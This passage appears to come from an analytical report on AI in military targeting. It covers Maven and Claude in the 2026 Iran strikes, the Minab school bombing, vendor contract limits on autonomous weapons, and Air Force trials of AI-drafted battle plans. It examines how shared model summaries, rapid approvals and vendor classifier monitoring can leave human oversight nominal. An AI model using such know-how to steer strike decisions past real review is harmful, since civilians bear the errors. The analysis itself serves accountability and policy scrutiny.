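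But the word "interface" may understate the model's influence. Operators no longer open and read the reports by hand, and an interface that summarizes them can omit sites, as in the depot example, where a summary of forty reports left out twenty-five. Identifying a point of interest is also close to creating a target. The Pentagon's directive defines selecting a target as identifying it for engagement, and a point of interest becomes a target as soon as an officer adopts it.

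Whichever reading is right, Maven does not count as an autonomous weapon under the existing definitions, because people decide whether to strike. The same was true of the planning model in the depot example, although Maven is closer to a weapon because its users can order a strike from the screen on which they found the target.

### What a thousand targets in a day can prove

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff can review many targets at once, so this rate does not rule out a proper review of each one. The average staff time for each target is the number of reviewers on duty, multiplied by the hours available and divided by the number of targets. With 100 reviewers on duty around the clock, that is 2.4 hours.

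| Reviewers on duty at any time | Average staff time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 48 hours |

Central Command has not published the number of reviewers, so readers cannot tell from the rate whether reviewers examined every target carefully or gave each one only the 20-second check that the Israeli officer B. described.

The work also did not have to fit into one day. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that the US compiles lists of fixed targets over many years and that reviewers look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Lawyers can therefore examine such a target long before a war. But staff added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, so much of the pressure on reviewers may have come before the strikes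 began.

Working in parallel doesn't help if one person has to approve every target. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets that day would have had 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. In practice, commanders delegate and approve lists prepared in advance. The number of people authorized to approve a strike therefore matters as much as the number who reviewed the files.

The pace later fell. By the White House's count, which Klare cites, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Yet some later targets may have had less review than the first thousand, because as forces work through a prepared list, staff have to find and check more of the remaining targets during the fighting. The averages don't distinguish targets prepared in advance from those found during the fighting.

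An exercise held before the war gives better evidence about human attention, because its staffing is known. In 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps used about 20. Cukor's percentages allow a rough check of CSIS's argument that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. If the 2,000 people spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they did the work of 60 full-time analysts. Even if Maven eliminated all data gathering, so that the corps' 20 staff could spend all their time on analysis, human analysis per target would fall by two-thirds.

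This is only a rough estimate. Cukor was speaking loosely and about military work in general, many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts, and one of the figures comes from an exercise rather than a war. The 20 may also have had better information. But the comparison suggests that the software replaces some of the thinking as well as the clerical work. If so, reviewers are more affected by whatever the software leaves out.

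A high tempo also multiplies mistakes. If one target in every 100 were wrong, a force that struck 1,000 would make ten mistakes, and one that struck 13,000 would make 130, however long each review took. Forecast International worries that fast deployment could overwhelm the ability to check the data. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Both warnings are plausible, but they are not findings about what reviewers in the Iran war did.

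### One model behind several approvals

Slow and conscientious approvals can still fail if they all rest on the same source. In the depot example, a validation board, a legal adviser and a commander each review the proposed strike. These three apparent safeguards would all depend on one language model if it had summarised the forty intelligence reports, ranked the depot, drafted the courses of action and worded the legal note.

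One of the forty reports mentions that a clinic has moved into the end shed, but the model's summary leaves this out. The site's ranking is therefore too high, because it counts only military value. None of the courses of action involves waiting until the patients have left. The legal note, which the model drafted from its own summary, records no protected building. All four documents reflect the same omission, but the commander may reasonably take their agreement as confirmation.

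Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that each of the three reviewers reads the original reports separately and notices the clinic seven times in ten. All three will miss it with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Next, suppose that they read only the model's summary, which omits the clinic one time in ten. When the summary includes it, they notice it as often as before. When the summary omits it, each has a 5 per cent chance of knowing about the clinic from somewhere else. The chance that all three approve the strike without knowing about the clinic is then

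0.9 × 0.3³ + 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 11 per cent,

about four times as high, with the same three signatures on the order.

A fourth reviewer who also read the summary would reduce the risk only to about 9 per cent. If that person read the original reports instead, the risk would fall to about 3 per cent. Adding a signature therefore reduces the risk much less than giving one of the signatories independent information.

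Human staff can have the same problem, since they share sources too and one captain's careless summary could mislead everyone above him. Maven may make independent checking easier because the original video and reports are available in the same program. A language model given the original reports afresh and told to look for reasons against the strike might find the clinic that the summary omitted. The danger comes from using one model for several steps in a row, each building on the last. In an older headquarters, different people would usually have done those steps, and their mistakes would have been less likely to coincide.

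The reporting from Iran supports only part of this scenario.

| Possible use of the model | What the public record supports |
|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Albergotti describes this as what Claude does in Maven |
| Pointing officers to places of interest | The New York Times article describes this |
| Ranking targets | Klare describes this for Maven and Claude combined, but no source shows that Claude did it |
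| Drafting courses of action | Stanley says that Maven does this, and Batir says that language models can help; Claude's part is an inference |
| Wording the legal note | Hypothetical |

The closest reported equivalent of a legal note is a policy library that uses a language model to help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. It does not address whether a strike is lawful.

However, one condition for the problem did exist, because the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on its classified networks, according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. If officers used Maven's language tools for several of these jobs in the Iran war, Anthropic's models did all of them. Michael was worried about depending on one supplier and wants the department to use several models in future. Using several models would help only if headquarters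 gave different steps to different models, and even then, models from different companies can overlook the same things.

Task-based definitions cannot capture this kind of influence because they are applied to one task at a time. An official using one would find four tasks, each followed by a human approval, and would correctly record that a person intervened every time. Defenders could again propose a repair, this time a rule requiring at least one person who approves a strike to work from material the model has neither selected nor summarised. The rule would be useful and short enough to add to the directive. But it regulates what the person knows, so it would add a different test to the definition rather than another task to its list.

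### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On the morning of 28 February, its teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. The missile struck at about 10:45, while pupils were still waiting. AP (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13, and 26 school staff. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168, while Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died.

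There is little doubt that the United States fired the missile, which was a Tomahawk, because no other country in the war uses them. By March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to the New York Times article. According to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Cooper conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump said in June that he did not think "it was us", and in July that outdated intelligence was a possible cause. In September, investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Their finding was more cautious than some of the headlines about it, though AP's headline, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in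 Iran strikes*, includes the word "possible".

The cause was also fairly clear by March. The school building had once belonged to the base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images show that the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as a military target, and officers at Central Command used those data to create the strike coordinates.

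A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery never became widely known among the staffs that develop targets. In a letter to the secretary of defense, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) dated the analyst's concern to 2019 and asked how the school came to be on preselected lists of verified targets. The lists of protected sites might have revealed the mistake, but a former Pentagon official said they were well known to be out of date and that cuts to the office responsible had stopped its updates.

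Senior commanders also had a more general warning that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The databases flagged this, and commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's sources. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If so, automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, is a poor description of what went wrong at that point, because the commanders disregarded a warning on their own systems to get targets quickly.

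Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty planners have whatever software they use. That seems right on the facts so far, because the changes were visible from above and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

### What AI had to do with it

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. They argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare far more images and records than a human team. They added that even an internet search would have turned up the school. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for a computer-vision check that compares old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

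Later accounts give AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, citing officials familiar with it. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, the inquiry identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus, quoted in that article, believes that a person made the final decision, but he had no stated role in the inquiry.

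The March and September accounts can both be true. People let the database go out of date, which required no language model. A program that draws its suggestions from the database would then recommend the school with the same confidence as it would a real barracks. "Recommended" could mean that Maven picked the site out of thousands and ranked it highly, or that it had much less influence and only displayed an entry from a list people had already drawn up. None of these accounts shows that Claude handled any document about the school.

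The strike is therefore weak evidence that a language model misled anyone, but it strongly suggests that several approvals can rely on one faulty source. The officers who set the coordinates relied on the agency's record, and the lawyers and the reviewers who looked at the target again before the attack may have done the same. The US military made the same mistake in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had taken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and the planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. A language model that used such a record could make the problem worse by turning one outdated entry into a fluent summary, a ranking and a plan. It could also help if someone told it to look for contradictions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that some targeting experts want a system that automatically compares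 targets with public services such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to examine.

The directive's categories describe the weapon accurately. A Tomahawk sent to set coordinates doesn't choose a target, and this one hit the building the officers had aimed it at. The strike is a real case like that of the clinic mistaken for a depot. The commander did not mean to attack a school, but the weapon worked as designed.

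A handful of records would go a long way towards settling what AI contributed:

- **The history of the building's database entry.** It would show who labelled the building as military, when anyone last reviewed the label, and where the analyst's note about the school ended up.
- **Maven's logs for the site.** They would show whether the software proposed the target or imported it from an existing list, how it ranked the target, and who opened the file and for how long.
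- **The prompts and answers of the language model.** If Claude summarised material about the compound, these would show whether the analyst's note or the warning about old data was in the material, and whether the summary kept it.
- **The review and approval papers.** They would show which images the reviewers opened in the last 48 hours, what the lawyer read, who overrode the warnings and how many other targets the same people were handling.

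The conclusion about AI's role depends on the answers. If the site came from an old list and no model processed its file, AI played almost no part in choosing it. If Maven raised the site from an obscure entry to a high priority, the software amplified a human mistake. If a summary dropped the warning, a language model removed a check that might have saved the school.

The investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command kept it and allowed only a few officers to see the interviews. By early July the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike had not begun. One US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the review, while other sources said both could have proceeded together. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Pentagon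 Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). A month after the elections, there is still no public sign of the report.

Some of these records may not exist. The directive's auditing requirement does not cover headquarters software, so whether anyone kept the prompts depends on other rules and on how Central Command set up the system.

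## Contract terms on "fully autonomous weapons"

On 27 February 2026, the day before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Its maker, Anthropic, had refused to let the US military use the model for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon would not let a supplier forbid a lawful use. Central Command still used Claude in the strikes because replacing it would take months (Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*).

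Anthropic's contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons defined them by task. OpenAI and Google accepted different wording the same year, and the three sets of terms differ on which uses they allow.

### A ban on one task against "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These restrictions were purely contractual. Nobody disputed in court that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering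 it.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the ban on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) described fully autonomous weapons as those that remove people from the loop "entirely" and "automate selecting and engaging targets", the same two critical functions as in the Pentagon's directive. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) also matches Anthropic's line to the December 2025 draft of the UN characterization. Amodei accepted nearly everything short of that line. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, named operational planning among Claude's existing uses, and thought that even fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

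In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. According to ASIS International, the deadline was 180 days. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told Amodei that the guardrails were "just not workable", in emails quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

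Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any wish to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reports. The department objected to a supplier having the power to forbid such weapons. It offered Anthropic new language, but the company complained that the attached "legalese" would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will", according to Fortune (2026).

### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

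OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines", one of which prohibits using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published contract language is weaker. The military may use the model for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

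The effect of that clause depends on how often rules require human control, and the Pentagon's directive rarely requires it once a weapon has passed the senior review. The clause therefore adds very little to what the department's own rules already prohibit. But breaking those rules would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement.

Those rules can also change. ASIS International points out that the department could rewrite its policy to permit fully autonomous weapons, and the White House has since ordered an update of the directive. OpenAI says the contract holds the military to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed. The published text supports this for testing, where it cites the directive dated 25 January 2023. But the sentence about human control gives no date, so a government lawyer could read "Department policy" to mean whatever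 policy is current. The wording that OpenAI and the department added on 2 March covers surveillance and intelligence agencies, not weapons.

Google followed later in the year with a contract that opened its Gemini models to classified work for "any lawful government purpose". According to terms quoted by The Next Web, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States. The same restriction covers "autonomous weapons (including target selection)" unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. "Should not" is weaker than the "will not" in OpenAI's contract. Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Elon Musk's xAI has also given the Pentagon broad classified access,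 according to Tom's Hardware, but less is known about its terms.

Anthropic's ban names a task and applies even where the law would permit that task. OpenAI's clause also names a task, but law and policy determine when the ban applies. Google's clause names two tasks and makes both depend on "appropriate" oversight, which nobody has defined. Only OpenAI adds a technical limit, by restricting its models to the cloud.

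### Three uses under each set of terms

The depot example can supply three uses for comparison:

- **Ranking targets.** The model ranks thirty suspected ammunition stores, and an officer picks from the list.
- **Drafting a strike plan.** The model writes the plan for attacking the depot, and the commander approves it.
- **Sending orders to drones.** Armed drones circle over the road and send video to a data centre. The model there chooses lorries and orders each drone to attack one, and nobody approves the individual orders.

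| Terms | Ranking targets | Drafting a strike plan | Sending orders to drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the attacks are lawful |
| Anthropic's ban | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| OpenAI's clause | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear: barred only if law or policy requires human control |
| OpenAI's cloud-only limit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since the model stays in the data centre |
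| Google's clause | Unclear | Allowed | Probably barred |

All the terms allow the strike plan, because none of them mentions planning. OpenAI's clause comes closest to prohibiting it, since it also bars the model from taking over "high-stakes decisions" that require a person's approval. But a commander who signs the model's draft has given that approval, even if he checked very little of it.

Anthropic's ban allows ranking because an officer remains in the loop. It would still allow ranking if she spent 20 seconds on each entry, as the Israeli officer B. did with Lavender's names. Google's clause might not, depending on how the words in brackets are read. If "target selection" is itself a restricted use, even a ranked list needs appropriate human oversight, and a lawyer could argue that 20 seconds is not enough. If the words only describe part of what an autonomous weapon does, the clause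 doesn't cover a list made for an officer. Under the first reading, Google's clause would be the only one of these to cover rubber-stamping. But Google gave up any veto over operational decisions, so it could do little if a unit preferred the second reading.

The orders to the drones separate the terms more clearly, but small changes to the example would change the answers. If an officer speaking to the drones through the model tells it to hit the two lorries at the front, the model passes on her choice, and Anthropic's ban does not apply. If she tells it to stop the convoy, the model has to choose which lorries to hit, and the ban applies. Only the prompt differs between the two cases; the software and radio link are the same. This is a realistic use, since the Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize for voice-controlled drone swarms. Google withdrew from that contest in February after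 an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Withdrawing set a firmer limit than Google's contract clause does, but only on what Google itself builds.

If an officer watches the drones and can call off an attack, the Pentagon's directive still classes them as autonomous weapons. Anthropic's ban may not cover them, because Amodei wrote of taking people out of the loop "entirely", and a supervisor is still partly in it. The parties could settle this with a definition in the contract, but that would not resolve the convoy example, because Anthropic would need to see the prompts to know which order the officer gave.

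### What a cloud-only limit rules out

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because this "would require edge deployment". An edge device is a computer at or near the place where its output takes effect, such as the processor inside a drone. A cloud model runs in a data centre, and users reach it over a network. Restricting models to the cloud looks like an attractive limit because where a program runs is much easier to check than what someone is using it for.

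Running the model remotely rules out some weapons. If the enemy jams the radio link, a drone that depends on a distant model can no longer receive instructions, while one with the model on board can keep searching for targets. A large model may also respond too slowly to steer a drone. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so a drone that waited five seconds for each correction would miss it.

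But the model can choose the target without steering the drone. It can pick out a lorry from the video and send the order, and a small tracking program on the drone can then follow the lorry. As long as the link works, the drones and the data centre together form an autonomous weapon system under paragraph 25 of the UN experts' report, because no person intervenes between the video and the attack. OpenAI's claim holds for weapons that must work without a link, but not for autonomous weapons in general. The limit also doesn't affect ranking targets or drafting plans, which are headquarters tasks well suited to a data centre.

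Running the model in the cloud matters more for letting OpenAI monitor its use. The company operates its own safety software around the model, including classifiers, programs that flag prohibited requests. It says this lets it verify independently that the military respects its red lines. OpenAI also keeps engineers with security clearances involved. Anthropic had nothing comparable, since the monitoring tool on its military models gave each prompt a risk score, but the company could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.

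A classifier could probably recognise a stream of attack orders addressed to drones. A ranked list of ammunition stores would be harder to classify, because the request and the answer look the same whether an officer studies the list for an hour, approves it in seconds or has a program forward it to a launcher. Those steps happen outside the model, where OpenAI's software cannot monitor them.

### Objecting to the weapon while supporting the targeting

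While the Pentagon was using Claude to help find targets, Anthropic said the model was too unreliable to choose them by itself. Amodei's reasons for this limit were reliability and oversight. In recorded remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved in a purely technical way. His concern about oversight was that an autonomous weapon cannot be relied on for the critical judgement that trained troops exercise.

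Neither reason is an objection to killing with the help of AI, so supporting targeting doesn't contradict them. A person can catch a mistake in a ranked list of targets before anyone acts on it, but nobody can correct a drone's mistake after it has hit the wrong lorry. If a model misidentifies 4 per cent of targets and reviewers catch three-quarters of those errors, about 1 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target. Without reviewers, 4 per cent do, and it is consistent to refuse that rate while accepting the lower one.

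The position is weaker if the reviewers catch few mistakes. If they caught one in ten, 3.6 per cent of the strikes would still be mistaken, which is hardly better than letting the model choose. Amodei's argument assumes an effective check, but Anthropic's terms did not require one, and the company could not see whether one took place. The ban rests on a sound distinction between checked and unchecked outputs, but its only criterion is whether a person was present.

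Anthropic could have asked for more, such as a requirement that an officer examine the underlying intelligence before approving any target Claude had ranked. That would have involved the company much more in military procedure. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, insisted that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". Naming a broad task kept the company out of operations, but it also left the company with no say over the approvals on which its argument depends.

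An argument based on reliability should also stop applying once a model becomes reliable enough. Amodei seemed to accept this, since he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving these systems. He says the Pentagon did not accept the offer. A clause based on that argument would name a standard the model must meet, and the parties would revisit it with each new model.

### Who should set the limit

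The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the operational uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer's think tank is sympathetic to the administration, and he filed a brief on the administration's side, but his point is serious. A commander needs to know before a battle which tools will be available. And if every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden tasks, staff would have to remember which model they could use for each task. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa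 moment’* that Michael wanted the same terms for all suppliers.

*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and Anthropic's models able to help stop them. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. The two sides give different accounts of the exchange (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If Michael's account is right, he had good reason to object, since nobody should have to call a supplier while missiles are in the air. But his objection is to how the exception would have worked, and a contract could exempt interceptors in writing, as the Pentagon's own directive exempts supervised missile defence from senior review.

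Anthropic replies that it knows how its models fail. Amodei told Michael that the proposed guardrails came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. The department can answer that it doesn't have to take a supplier's word for what a model can do, because it tests each new Claude model before approving it, and any autonomous weapon built on one would have to pass the realistic trials the directive requires. This is a strong answer for weapons if the department keeps its rules and applies them strictly. It is weaker for headquarters software, which gets no such review, but Anthropic had not asked for limits there.

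The government's objection to a supplier's veto is also hard to reconcile with the deal it made with OpenAI instead. Anthropic could not see or interrupt what the military did with Claude. OpenAI runs software around its model, can update it and keeps "full discretion" over it, so it has more practical power to obstruct an operation than Anthropic had. The department may have judged that a company that had accepted use for all lawful purposes would be unlikely to use that power. If so, it objected less to the supplier's technical control than to the supplier's claim to decide which uses are acceptable.

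Congress could settle the question by statute instead of leaving it to the military and its suppliers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by ASIS International, argues that Anthropic would probably have been more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A statute would apply equally to every supplier's model, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever it prohibited. Congress would still need to define autonomous weapons, and a definition copied from these contracts would not cover the ranked list or the strike plan.

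Anthropic has challenged the supply-chain label in two courts, because Hegseth imposed it under two statutes. The federal district court in California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated the first statute. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, reviewing the label under the second statute, refused in April to suspend it. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The label under the second statute stands unless the full appeals court agrees to rehear the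 case, as Anthropic asked it to do on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

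## Trials of AI-generated military plans

The Pentagon's directive, the UN characterization and the AI companies' contracts do not restrict the drafting of plans, although a plan covers more than a target list does. A plan sets out whether to attack at all, what to attack, with which weapons, in what order and at whose risk. According to Breaking Defense, the US Air Force wants its planning software to produce options ranging from striking a hostile force to resupplying a friendly one.

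*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a programme for which Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are building language-model agents that draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees similar uses in supplying artillery with ammunition and in the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. It found that the main obstacle in both cases was access to the data rather than writing the software.

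### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most detailed public comparison of human and machine plans comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Software teams built small AI tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force compared the tools' output with plans that personnel made by hand. After the first round, in April, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

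The second round, in the summer, tested the tools on a narrow task called "match effectors", which means finding the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. Six companies and one in-house team took part. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software's accuracy was "on par" with people's. It added that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, so 30 per cent of at least one tool's recommendations were invalid.

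Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious than the press release, telling reporters that some of the machine plans were not completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. The errors were subtle, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors take more expertise to catch than blatant ones.

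The third round, in September, set broader problems for American, Canadian and British personnel and for seven teams' tools.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a known target | Plan an airstrike, move aircraft from a damaged base, protect a drifting ship and similar problems |
| People | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
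| Workable options, people | No figure given | 48 per cent |
| Workable options, tools | 70 per cent in one case | 97 per cent for the best tool |

The figures for the third round come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by Henley, an Air Force public-affairs writer. The article does not state how many plans the Air Force judged, who judged them or what made a plan "viable". It also compares the best tool with typical human crews, which favours the tools, since the best crew presumably did better than 48 per cent.

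Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put people under stress and took them outside their normal training, giving them an hour to solve problems across several domains of warfare. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the developers of the winning tool had converted all of it into a form their software could process. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

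The general's example of a bad plan was bad because of weather, which the third round did not fully simulate. People introduced airfield closures and delays by hand, so the 97 per cent is poor evidence that the developers have solved the weather problem. Producing options is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If software did all 13 steps, got each one right 97 per cent of the time independently of the others, and nobody corrected its errors, about a third of the plans would contain an error (1 − 0.97¹³ ≈ 0.33).

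In May 2026 the Air Force began to join these steps in its MASH experiment, which DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes. The experiment ran three tools in sequence, with the first identifying and categorizing the entities in the incoming data, the second matching them with available forces, and the third producing courses of action. One captain said his team could finish five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one. In DASH 2 a person had supplied the target, whereas in MASH the first tool's output determined what the later tools planned around.

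Another DASH round, in July 2026, changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no error rates.

It is unclear how much of this applies to general-purpose models, because each tool had one defined function and the Air Force has not named the companies or described how their tools worked. Ohlund mentioned that language models might invent facts, but his team saw no invented facts. A trial with language models had a less favourable result for planning. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division gave every staff section its own chatbot, trained on military doctrine, and took the chatbots to a large field exercise in April 2026. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said afterwards that the staff had not used them to develop courses of action, because language models "don't really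 understand three-dimensional space".

The brigade did use the models for orders and for mission analysis, in which the staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), it could issue a warning order in under half an hour, and its battalions had their orders 72 hours early. Bell credited this with giving them time to rehearse a defence that held. This is one commander's account, without a comparison unit. The case also shows that a model still influences the plan when people write the courses of action, because they write them to solve the problem that the mission analysis describes.

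### Three plans for one bridge

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A commander cannot read 300 plans, so a person or software must first cut them to a handful. That cut can matter more than the commander's choice among the remaining plans.

The commander in the earlier example wants the enemy's guns to run short of shells within ten days. The shells cross a river by a single road bridge on their way from the railhead. A staff officer asks a language model for ways to stop them. The model drafts five plans and scores each from 0 to 10 on how soon it would work, how safe it would be for the crews and how long it would keep the shells from getting through. The commander receives the three plans with the highest totals.

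| Plan | Speed | Crew safety | Lasting effect | Total | Civilian access | Total with civilian access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the bridge with cruise missiles | 9 | 10 | 7 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Bomb the bridge at night | 9 | 6 | 9 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Attack the bridge with drones | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Destroy the cranes at the railhead | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Attack lorries on the road each night | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 7 | 24 |

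The commander spends an hour on the three plans, and nobody hurries or pressures him. He questions the planners about air defences, rejects the top-ranked missile strike because he may need the missiles later, and orders the night bombing. All three plans would have destroyed the bridge, which carries the only road from the town to its hospital. If the model had also scored civilian access, an attack on the cranes would have ranked first and the drone attack would have dropped off the list.

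The model's output contained no argument against the cranes, and no approval step covered them. The three scoring criteria had already determined the target, so the commander chose only between weapons. He even overruled the top-ranked plan, which would count as independent judgment in the usual experiments on whether people accept or reject a machine's recommendation.

The order and wording of the plans can have a similar effect. A commander with ten minutes instead of an hour may read only the first plan closely. A senior airman quoted by ExecutiveGov said that the DASH tools mostly gave reasons for their rankings. These reasons help a careful reader check the rankings, but they also make the first choice easier to accept. The same consequence of a strike could be described as "some disruption to civilian traffic" or as "ambulances will take forty minutes longer to reach the hospital".

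The existing definitions exclude the model here, as they did in the depot strike. The DASH measure would not reveal a problem either, because it rates each plan separately. Three workable plans for destroying the same bridge would score 100 per cent.

A reviewer who checks only which task the model performs will not notice whether its three plans share a target, because the task is the same either way. Defenders of task-based definitions could again lengthen the list of tasks that require review by adding "generating courses of action". The new entry would be easy to apply, since the Air Force already divides command and control into named functions and tests its tools on them one at a time, but it would not fix this problem. A more effective rule would cover the plans themselves. The staff should state what all the plans have in common and include at least one plan without that feature.

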